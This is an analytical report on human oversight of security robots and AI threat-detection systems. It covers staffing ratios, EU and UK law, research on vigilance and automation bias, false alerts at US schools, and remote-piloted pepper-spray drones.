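One Asylon employee supervises six to eight robots across several sites, according to The Next Web. This is the clearest figure from commercial security work, but nobody has independently measured how well this works. Cobalt says one specialist can cover several sites and robots because most sites see little activity, but it doesn't give a number. In Times Square, there were two police officers for one robot.

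Asylon's figure looks demanding given Henry's estimate of 90 per cent autonomy. If that means 90 per cent of the time, each moving robot needs a tenth of an operator's time. With eight robots moving at once, the waits would be those in the third row of the table, even if the operator had no alerts to review. The real load may be lower, because road crossings and doorways are predictable and the company can stagger patrols so that robots reach them at different times. Some of the eight robots may also be charging while others walk.

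An operator can be assigned far more robots than are moving at any one time. ASIS International reported in about 2024 that Asylon's robots completed 300 to 350 missions a day, all run from one centre. Assuming an average mission of half an hour, only six or seven robots across the fleet would have been moving at once, on average. Most missions probably ran at night, so the peak would have been higher. A buyer should ask for the largest number of moving robots that one operator has supervised at once, and for the waiting times on that shift.

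Robots still need a lot of human work even when one operator oversees eight of them. Staffing one operator post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Spread over six to eight robots, that is between half and three-quarters of a full-time job per robot. Asylon charges $120,000 to $170,000 a year for a service that includes the operators, so its customers pay for this work without employing the operators themselves.

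Planning research can easily make ratios of people to robots look better established than they are. *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (Khatim and Arief, 2026) presents a mathematical model for choosing where to put command centres for oil facilities and how many people and robots to station there. The researchers tested one person for every three, five and ten robots, but these ratios are assumptions, and most of the other inputs are synthetic. They acknowledge that the model leaves out operators' workload and their trust in the robots.

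Khatim and Arief report that costs fall by up to 27 per cent between a scenario in which one person supervises up to three robots (1:3) and one in which a person supervises up to ten (1:10). But robots also became 20 per cent cheaper between the scenarios, and the amount of work that needed people changed, so the saving can't be credited to the supervision ratio, which probably had little effect. The cheapest plan in the 1:3 scenario used 149 people and 207 robots, although the ratio alone required only 69 people. In the 1:10 scenario, the cheapest plan used 98 people, where the ratio required 26. Even the most automated plan had only about 2.6 robots per person because the model assumed that the sites needed people for other work, so the study doesn't support letting one operator watch ten robots in a mall.

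### The staff who work beside the robot

Guards, cleaners and receptionists reach a stuck robot long before its supplier does, so the supplier's control over it depends partly on their cooperation. These staff can also prevent a deployment. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to introduce a talking tabletop robot. It was not a security robot, but the researchers had to persuade the same kinds of people.

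At a university's student services centre, the project was cancelled because the management changed shortly before the planned start. The researchers spent months rebuilding the relationship, showed the new managers videos and all the dialogues the robot might use, and eventually got permission. At a charity for refugees and asylum seekers, the staff at first refused because they hadn't seen the robot and couldn't imagine it working beside them. A live demonstration changed their minds, although they still wanted the robot in the lounge rather than the room where they helped visitors.

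Two cases can't show that demonstrations usually work, and people may accept a robot that gives advice more easily than one that records them. But security suppliers follow similar advice. Before committing to buy the service, Citizens Bank had Asylon bring its robot and drone to the campus so that employees could ask questions. Asylon often holds a session in a customer's cafeteria during the robot's first week or two.

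Such sessions help people get used to the robot but don't necessarily teach anyone to control it. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) offers more practical help, with 48 topics to consider before, during and after a trial, including who will handle the robot on site and what they should do when it fails. It recommends visiting the building at the hours when the robot will work, testing the Wi-Fi in several places, keeping emergency exits clear and staying in touch with guards and cleaners.

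One of the researchers used the checklist for a trial in a university hall and wrote two short guides for the robot's handlers, one on starting it and one on what to do when something went wrong. The handlers could then fix simple problems without her. Even with the checklist, one of the robot's motors overheated after more people came than the team expected and the robot moved more as a result. The researchers wrote the list for academic studies and refined it through interviews with six experts, but they haven't compared deployments with and without it.

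High staff turnover is an additional problem for security companies. The Next Web cites a University of California report that put annual turnover among American security guards at 89 per cent in 2024. At that rate, a building with ten guards would see about nine departures a year, and before long few of the guards on duty would have seen a demonstration held when the robot arrived. Each new guard needs to learn where the stop button is, how to move the robot and whom to call, preferably before the first night shift. The manager could test this by asking a guard, without warning, to stop and move the robot.

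### When EU law requires human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, recognise the risk of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A mall would not meet this requirement if it gave a night guard a screen but no power to cancel an alert.

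These duties don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a system is already on the market before its date, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have separate rules.

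A security robot isn't automatically high-risk. It depends on what the AI does.

| What the robot's AI does | Does Article 14 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Reports open doors or the presence of a person, without identifying anyone | Generally not | – |
| Compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist | Yes | December 2027 |
| Monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour | Yes | December 2027 |
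| Uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping for people | Possibly, if the machine needs an outside safety assessment | August 2028 |

The last row is uncertain because negotiators reconsidered in 2026 how the AI Act should apply to machinery. A manufacturer should check the amended text before relying on that date. The row probably would not apply to a robot that uses a conventional certified laser scanner to stop, even if AI plans its route.

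Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising passers-by by their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can make an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. A robot that compares faces with a staff list would probably also need the two-person check if employees did nothing to take part in the identification. Unlocking a door by deliberately presenting one's face is different, because it only confirms a claimed identity.

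Two checks per match can require a lot of staff. The station with 50 cameras and 170 false matches a day would need 340 checks to reject them, which would take five hours and 40 minutes at one minute each. A site with a single operator at night couldn't act on any match until someone else had reviewed it. Even with two checks, face recognition may still be unlawful, because data protection law restricts it and the AI Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places.

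### Rules for machinery, and a British comparison

Ordinary patrol robots are more likely to fall under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and generally requires an emergency stop. A remotely controlled machine must also stop automatically if the driver loses control or no valid signal arrives within a set time, so the watchdog is legally required. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles that could be in danger.

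The regulation also requires autonomous machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must accurately show a remote supervisor how the machine is moving and warn of dangerous situations. It lets the supervisor start or stop the machine or send it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive, but these requirements do not guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention.

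The regulation doesn't set a maximum number of robots per supervisor, and neither does Article 14. A company with ten robots per operator would have to show that the operator could still understand what was happening and intervene. Waiting times from a busy shift would be good evidence of this, unlike the number of robots per operator stated in the contract.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 14. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 regulates significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply if the decision relies on biometric data used to identify someone. An automatic ban from a chain of shops after a face match might count as a significant decision, but a robot blocking a corridor would not.

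British law therefore focuses on how an organisation treats the person affected, while Article 14 also regulates how the manufacturer designs the system. The British act does not generally require two people to check a face match, so one reviewer may be enough if that person really considers the evidence and has the power to reject the match. Great Britain's machinery rules, which cover the robot's movement, still follow the older EU directive. They include emergency stops and automatic stopping when a remote control signal fails, but not the new supervisory function.

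## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, and Asylon promises that a person verifies every threat. Both depend on the person noticing when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1940s, mostly on people watching dials and screens, and have found several situations in which it often fails.

### Four arguments for a person

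People who want to keep a human in control usually argue that a person can understand unusual situations, calm a confrontation, use legal authority and answer for the result. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

The claim about unusual situations has the most direct support. Baltimore County, in Maryland, runs gun-detection software from Omnilert on its school cameras. The state's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The service employs human reviewers, although the figure may include some automatic filtering. Reviewers can also suggest a milder response. ZeroEyes (2026) describes alerting a Californian school to a student with a plastic water gun, which staff could handle without the police. Buyers hope for this kind of judgement from a person,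 though the example comes from a press release.

Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, told 404 Media that calming a tense situation takes a human touch. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but independent evidence suggests that people can learn to do it. In *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (2022), Robin Engel and colleagues studied the police department in Louisville, Kentucky, which gave its officers de-escalation training in stages. After the training, incidents involving force fell by 28 per cent and injuries to the public by 26 per cent. The study compared trained officers with untrained ones, so it doesn't show whether an untrained night guard would do better than a robot, or how well an operator could calm someone through a loudspeaker.

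A guard can usually tell people to leave on the owner's behalf, but in many places can detain somebody only in limited circumstances. Legal authority also doesn't make a decision correct, since even an officer with full powers of arrest can act on a false alert.

Finally, a person can explain a decision, lose a job over it or appear in court. That gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but it helps only if they have enough information and time to decide differently.

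The main objections to human control are that people are slow, expensive, tired and inconsistent, and may approve whatever the software shows them. A buyer can work out the cost from the staffing ratio, but testing the other objections requires experiments.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours. It moved one step a second, and they had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the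 next three half-hours. Mackworth also found that a break every half-hour prevented the decline.

Mackworth's task most resembles that of an operator on the loop, who watches live video in case a robot makes a mistake. The operator's job is harder in one way, because the robot may make a mistake once a week instead of every two and a half minutes. Alerts make the job easier, since the operator doesn't have to watch an empty corridor for movement.

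But even rested people miss rare things, which is a problem when they review alerts. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could distinguish them from clutter just as well but were much more willing to answer that nothing was there. This tendency also reduces false alarms, which makes it hard for others to notice.

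Baltimore County's reviewers work under similar odds. Matthews reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the schools over two years required a call to the police. Suppose the software recognises 99 per cent of visible guns and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 per cent of the real alerts. Together they would catch

0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 69 per cent

of the visible guns. Real reviewers may do much better, because an alert shows them an enlarged picture of one object and they have more at stake than a volunteer in a laboratory. However, nobody can tell from the software's detection rate alone.

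Trained people who know the stakes still miss threats. In 2015, undercover agents got weapons and other banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to TIME. In one test, an alarm sounded, but the screener who patted the agent down didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back. The agents in these field tests were trying to get through, and poor equipment or procedures may have contributed, so the result is not a measure of vigilance. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and machines, but the government keeps the detailed results secret.

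### Approving what the software suggests

Automation bias can lead an operator to overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or to act on an alert that other evidence contradicts.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch a computer's mistakes, both missed events and wrong recommendations. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some of the students also had a computer aid that pointed out most of the events. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, the students followed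 it about 65 per cent of the time.

Students are not professional operators, but they had the correct information in front of them, which a remote reviewer with one blurred image often lacks.

Face recognition makes the reviewer's job harder still, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person it is searching for. David White, James Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications. Given a photograph and a list of candidates, students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, so experience alone apparently didn't help. But highly trained specialists scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups, so training can help.

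The EU requires two people to confirm a face match, but a lookalike who fools one reviewer will probably fool the other. If each reviewer accepts one false match in five, both would accept one in 25 with independent mistakes and one in five with identical mistakes. The true figure would lie between the two.

In December 2025, human review failed to stop a false alert at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. The student was wearing a military costume for a dress-up day. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm an alert before it reaches the school or the police (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). The school went into lockdown. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him that, on closer review, the suspected rifle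 might be a band instrument.

The analysts may have trusted the software too much, or they may have doubted the picture but decided that a needless lockdown was safer than missing a gun. Omnilert describes the second policy in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A company could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the same pictures to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group what the software had concluded.

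### Taking over in the middle of a task

The time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do than those who had stayed involved in the decisions.

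Most of the later experiments involve automated cars. A 2019 analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took back control after 2.7 seconds on average. Regaining steady control can take much longer. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled.

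Remote operators may need more or less time than that, because their view is narrower but their machine is usually slower. A security robot moving at walking pace would cover 47 metres in 35 seconds. Unlike a car on a motorway, it can normally stop while the operator looks around, so a slow recovery delays the robot but need not cause a collision. A slow recovery is much more dangerous if the robot is already blocking an escalator or if a drone is drifting towards someone.

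Suppliers who quote the time from a robot's request for help to the operator's first command are measuring how quickly the operator responds, which is easier than understanding the situation. A better test would be to freeze the video 5, 15 and 30 seconds after the operator connects and ask the operator where the nearest people are, which way they are moving and why the robot stopped.

### How a bag of crisps brought armed police to a school

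On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, in Baltimore County, as possibly holding a gun. About 20 minutes later, police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The alert came from a fixed camera, but one from a security robot would go through the same kind of human review.

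The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The first row adds the review that Omnilert described to the press. The dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | Approved the alert and forwarded it |
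| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | The schools' safety director, a safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's own police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7.21 p.m. | Police dispatchers | Sent officers to the school |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

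The reviewers responsible for the decision therefore reached the right answer within about two minutes. Police came because someone outside that review acted on the original alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline and Omnilert's statements place it before.

The principal missed the cancellation and learned of it only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that she had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. A person doing this on a phone could easily overlook the separate text that cancelled the alert. Under the schools' procedure, principals receive alerts for awareness and the central safety office decides whether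 to call the police, but the software gave her what she needed to start a response by herself.

Several other people could have stopped the mistake. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and one police officer had helped to cancel it. This information either did not reach the officers who drove to the school or did not stop them. They were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which is much more alarming than an image that software flagged and three people rejected. The complaint alleges that they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, a claim that no court has yet tested. They looked at it after the search, and WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several of them concluded that the object looked more like a bag. The police department says its officers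 responded appropriately to the information they had.

The case supports both sides of the argument. The safety staff saw what the software could not, as supporters of human review would expect, but people who looked at much the same image reached different conclusions. According to the complaint, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that the object was a gun, Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the alert, three officials rejected it and the principal thought it worth reporting. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position of the student's hand and a reflective object, so better software might have prevented the first mistake, but it would not have fixed the way people passed on the cancellation.

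The inspector general also tried to check how well the district had trained its staff. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody could produce attendance records. The district retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025.

### The wrong button in Shenzhen

Human control can also cause accidents. In 2016, the robot at the Shenzhen technology fair drove into a glass panel. 方 reports that, according to the organisers, an exhibitor's employee had pressed the wrong direction key.

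Such slips are rare for any one command but add up over a shift. At the indoor rate in the Munich field test, operators would take over a robot about 54 times in eight hours of driving. If each takeover requires ten direction commands and the operator presses the wrong key once in 1,000 commands (both assumed figures), each robot would move the wrong way about once every two shifts. Usually it would go backwards for a moment and hurt nobody, but it might cause harm beside a glass wall or a child.

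By the manufacturer's account, the Shenzhen robot's obstacle sensors were off, so they could not stop the robot when the employee made a mistake. A human and a machine protect each other only if each can still stop the other's errors; otherwise, adding a person can make the robot less safe. A security robot should keep its obstacle sensors on during teleoperation, and an operator who needs to switch them off, for example to push through a curtain, should have to confirm it and drive very slowly.

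### Operators who take the blame

The Shenzhen manufacturer also said the accident had nothing to do with the robot's quality. The employee pressed the wrong key, but the company had designed a machine that could drive with its obstacle sensors off. Blaming only the employee would leave that design unchanged.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for its failure, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the autopilot had disconnected and abruptly left them in control of a confusing aircraft.

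Elish's argument weakens the claim that a human in the loop gives the public someone to hold responsible. A company could provide that person by paying an operator to press "approve" 400 times a night, then blaming them for the one approval that led to harm. However, some operators who get the blame did make careless mistakes. Investigators can distinguish a careless operator from a scapegoat by checking what was on the operator's screen, how long they had to respond and whether the command they needed would have worked.

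Kenwood falls somewhere in between on those questions. The principal had time to telephone the safety office, and the cancellation was on her phone, but the alert's design made it easy to miss. After the incident, both the superintendent and Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, which left the principal's mistake as the obvious explanation.

On 17 November 2026, the four students whom police had detained sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several individuals, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The individuals include the safety director who had helped cancel the alert, IBTimes UK reports. The students want a court to bar the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

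### Oversight as an excuse for a poor tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and compared the tasks they assign to people with experimental evidence on how well people perform them. He concluded that people mostly can't do these tasks. Worse, he argues, such policies can legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any doubt about the software by pointing to the person who checks it.

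The superintendent's defence of the Kenwood alert resembles Green's description. "The program is based on human verification," she told WMAR-2 News, adding that it had done what it was supposed to do. Her reply doesn't address whether the software should raise so many alerts. A lawyer for the students says it produces 12 false positives a day across the county.

Green wants an agency to justify using the tool at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public gets a chance to approve or reject it. He doesn't propose removing the human reviewers. Without them, Baltimore County would have had perhaps 300 false alerts a day from Omnilert instead of 12. Green wrote about governments, and no public body would normally vote on a mall's security robot, but the owner or insurer could still demand the same evidence.

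### What evidence would show that review works?

A reviewer's overall accuracy is nearly useless as evidence because almost all alerts are false. Suppose 1,000 alerts include five real guns. That rate, 0.5 per cent, is in line with the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1 per cent of alerts needed the police.

| Reviewer | Real guns confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Correct decisions |
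|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 99.5% |
| Confirms 80% of guns and 2% of false alerts | 4 of 5 | 20 of 995 | 97.9% |
| Approves everything | 5 of 5 | 995 of 995 | 0.5% |

When nearly all alerts are false, a reviewer can get the best accuracy score by dismissing every alert without looking at the picture. A supplier should therefore report missed threats and wrongly approved alerts separately, for both its human reviewers and its software.

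Real threats are too rare to show how often reviewers miss them, so measuring this requires test cases. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught one. A security company could send its reviewers similar **seeded alerts**, using volunteers with replica guns in the customer's own corridors. It should also include harmless objects such as clarinets and crisp bags, because otherwise a reviewer who approves every alert would pass. The system has to intercept each seeded alert after the reviewer's decision and before it reaches a guard or the police.

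Seeded alerts may improve performance as well as measure it. With 12 alerts a day and one in 200 of them real, one seeded gun a day would raise the share of alerts with a gun from 0.5 per cent to about 8 per cent. In Wolfe's first experiment, the miss rate when targets appeared 10 per cent of the time was about half the rate when they appeared 1 per cent of the time. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. A few minutes of practice at the start of a shift might therefore have the same effect as seeded alerts, with fewer interruptions.

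Measuring a team's miss rate takes time. If a team misses three of 50 seeded guns, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent. At one test a day, even that rough estimate would take seven weeks, and measuring each reviewer separately would take several times longer.

A test should also give reviewers the same amount of time they have on a real shift. ZeroEyes says its staff can confirm and send an alert in as little as three to five seconds after detection. The Kenwood safety staff took about two minutes and reached the right decision. One comparison can't show that slower review is better, and two minutes would be far too long in a shooting like the one in Nashville, where the student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A school could take steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as locking its outer doors, while a second person checks the picture. A reviewer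 can usually take the full two minutes if the alert is about an open office door.

Seeded alerts wouldn't have exposed the weakness at Kenwood, because the reviewers there made the right decision. They had the authority to cancel the alert but couldn't make everyone else obey the cancellation. A cancellation should replace the original picture on every recipient's screen and block the button that forwards it. The block can't be absolute, because staff must still be able to call the police if they see something new. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to the Omnilert app, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Reducing the number of recipients would help most if only people with a role in the decision received alerts, at least until the reviewers had made it.

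The message to the police needs as much care as the review. It should include the picture, state that software raised the alert, name the person who confirmed it and give the phone number of someone who knows the alert's current status. At Kenwood, four minutes passed between the principal's call and the reported dispatch, long enough for a dispatcher to phone the safety office and ask whether the alert was still active.

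A building owner can test the whole chain with an exercise that everyone involved knows may happen. Reviewers cancel a harmless practice alert. Ten minutes later, a manager who has seen only the original picture reports the alert to a person playing the police dispatcher. The chain fails the test if the simulated officers set out without hearing that the alert was cancelled.

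## Can remote pilots safely use force inside a school?

Campus Guardian Angel is a drone system that a few American schools are installing. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes the drones and employs the pilots, who aim to confront an attacker within 15 seconds of an alert. The drones can spray or ram the person the pilots pick out. By comparison, the safety staff at Kenwood High School took about two minutes to decide that a gun alert was false. Nobody has yet used the system in a real shooting, so the evidence comes from demonstrations, drills and a laboratory study of a different machine.

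### From the panic button to the pepper gel

The drones sit on chargers in locked boxes around the school. When a teacher presses a panic button or raises the alarm in an app, the alert goes to an operations centre in Austin. Staff there open a 3D map of the building and the video from its security cameras, then launch the nearest drones and fly them over the internet. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* described a team of 11 people, who divide the work as follows:

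- Four pilots fly the drones.
- A threat tracker follows the armed person's movements.
- A camera operator picks the most useful views and shares them with the team and the police.
- A commander directs the pilots to the attacker.
- Liaisons talk to police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm.

The commander has typically done hostage rescue in the special forces or a police SWAT team, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. Having a commander lets the pilots concentrate on flying, but they may be acting on someone else's judgement of who the attacker is.

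In Prieur's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says the drone sounds a siren while the team orders the person to drop the gun and surrender. If that fails, he says, the pilot uses pepper spray, then flies the drone into the person if they still don't stop. If somebody is already shooting people, the team skips the warning and goes straight to ramming or pepper gel, the company's director of tactical operations said in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

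The company wants to launch within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. These are targets, not results from real emergencies. Marston says an early demonstration, in which three special forces soldiers played the attackers, proved the targets achievable, but Government Technology's account gives no measured times.

### Which schools have the drones?

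Deltona High School, near Orlando in Florida, was the first, and has about 40 drones for about 1,800 pupils, in 13 boxes of three, according to Tampa Bay 28. The boxes are in the auditorium, the cafeteria, the gym and several classrooms, and the company says it did not set out to protect the whole school. The start date slipped several times. Hartman, in *Photos*, gave the end of March 2026 for the Florida schools, and Beecher Local's *States consider drones to stop school shootings* (2026) gave 1 May for Deltona. The school began using the system in the autumn, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*.

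Florida's first $557,000 also covers Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale, and Godby High School in Tallahassee. The state has approved another $564,000 for the following school year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), and plans to add three districts. Georgia set aside $550,000 for five high schools, which DroneXL (2026) named in June. Troup County High School was not on that list, but a district official said in late September that it expected 24 drones within a month, so Georgia's plans have apparently changed. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own drones.

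In mid-October 2026, most of these schools were still waiting for the system to become operational. Police1 reported statements to that effect from officials in Florida and Georgia, covering five or more participating schools. The Broward County district, which includes Boyd H. Anderson, said it "has not evaluated, endorsed or authorized any specific drone capabilities", including pepper spray. A school can therefore be part of the trial without having agreed to the use of force. Two Texas districts took a similar position. *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?* (Magill, 2025) found that they were interested in the drones but not in the pepper spray or flash-bang grenades.

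In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, was developing a Taser-armed drone for schools. Much of its ethics board resigned, worried that the drones would stun innocent pupils or that hackers would abuse them, and Axon halted the work. Brecourt Solutions, a newer competitor, wants its drone to disable the gun instead of the person. Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* reported in November 2026 that the drone would hit the weapon and release small magnets to jam it. A person flies the drone with help from its software. The company hopes to deliver it by the end of 2027, but no independent party has verified its tests.

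### Where the 15 seconds go

Flying a drone from 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) away adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 8 milliseconds each way, or 16 for the round trip. Real cables take longer routes, which adds some delay. Processing the video also adds delay, but a pilot in the school's office would have to wait for that too.

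Human decisions and flying around obstacles take up nearly all the available time. If the team launches in five seconds, it has ten left to find the attacker, agree on the target and get there. If the nearest box is 60 metres away and the drone averages 10 metres per second, including turns, the flight takes six seconds. That leaves four to find the attacker and agree on the target. The table shows what happens when conditions get worse. All the times except the five-second launch target are assumptions.

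| Situation | Launch | Find attacker and agree | Fly 60 metres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear alert, empty corridor | 5 s | 4 s | 6 s | 15 s |
| Crowd halves the drone's speed | 5 s | 4 s | 12 s | 21 s |
| Alerts from several rooms | 5 s | 15 s | 6 s | 26 s |
| Several alerts and a crowd | 5 s | 15 s | 12 s | 32 s |

In *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), school safety consultant Michael Dorn says that many teachers often press their buttons at once during a real attack, and that the attacker may have moved to another part of the building by the time anyone works out where he is. Marston replies that his team can talk directly to the teachers who pressed the buttons. That would help, but even a short conversation could use up all four seconds.

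The drones' response times are also counted from the alert rather than the first shot. If a teacher takes ten seconds to recognise gunfire and press the button, a drone that meets its target arrives 25 seconds after the shooting began, too late for an attack as short as the one in Nashville. The company says school shootings typically last 120 seconds, according to WSVN's *Drone program expands to new Florida districts* (2026). In an attack of that length, the drones would have 95 seconds to distract the attacker. If they took the full 60 seconds from the alert to incapacitate him, he would have been shooting for 70 seconds. They might still save lives, because an attacker who is looking at a drone has less time to aim at people.

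### What ramming does to a body

The drones can ram a person at up to 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres per second. Each kilogram of drone then carries

½ × 1 × 26.8² ≈ 360 joules.

Reports differ on the drone's weight. Geo News puts it at about one kilogram, while The Washington Times (2025) reported four to six pounds, or 1.8 to 2.7 kilograms. Its kinetic energy could therefore be anywhere from 360 to about 980 joules, compared with 171 joules for the 190-kilogram K5 robot at walking pace.

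Under the collision model used for falling drones, a one-kilogram drone would put about 290 joules into a collision with a person's head, about 18 times as much as a Skydio R10 falling from 2.5 metres. Marston compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat. The comparison is fair, but a bat can kill if it hits someone's head, so whether the drone is "non-lethal" depends on where it strikes and whom. A small child would be in more danger than a grown man.

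A drone needs room to reach such speeds. If it accelerates at twice the strength of gravity (an assumed figure), it needs about 18 metres to reach 60 miles per hour. Across a nine-metre classroom it would reach 42 miles per hour, with half the energy it has at 60. In a long corridor, the pilot may be unable to stop the drone in time after deciding to strike. With half a second to react and equally strong braking, a drone flying at 60 miles per hour would travel another 32 metres before it stopped. A pilot who recognised a pupil's face at ten metres could only try to swerve, and in a crowded corridor the drone might then hit another pupil.

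### Picking out the attacker

Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might target a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the attacker. Marston answers that people fly every drone, and that their commander, who has at least ten years of hostage rescue experience, can tell who the suspect is and when he is about to shoot. Such experience probably helps when the camera shows somebody firing, but it helps less if the attacker has stopped to reload or put the gun in a bag, or if a teacher has just taken it from him.

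"The person with the gun" may also describe several people. Deltona has a full-time deputy and guardians (staff armed under a Florida programme), and plain-clothes officers may arrive within minutes. Showing photographs of all armed employees on the commander's screen would be a simple precaution, but it wouldn't identify officers from elsewhere.

False alarms increase the risk of targeting the wrong person. If a teacher mistakes a dropped tray for a shot and presses the button, there is no attacker, and the only armed people the team can find are those protecting the school. A team that expects an attacker and has seconds to act might well mistake one of them for the attacker. Campus Guardian Angel's team has to be just as ready to conclude that there is no attacker, but the 15-second target pressures it to assume there is one.

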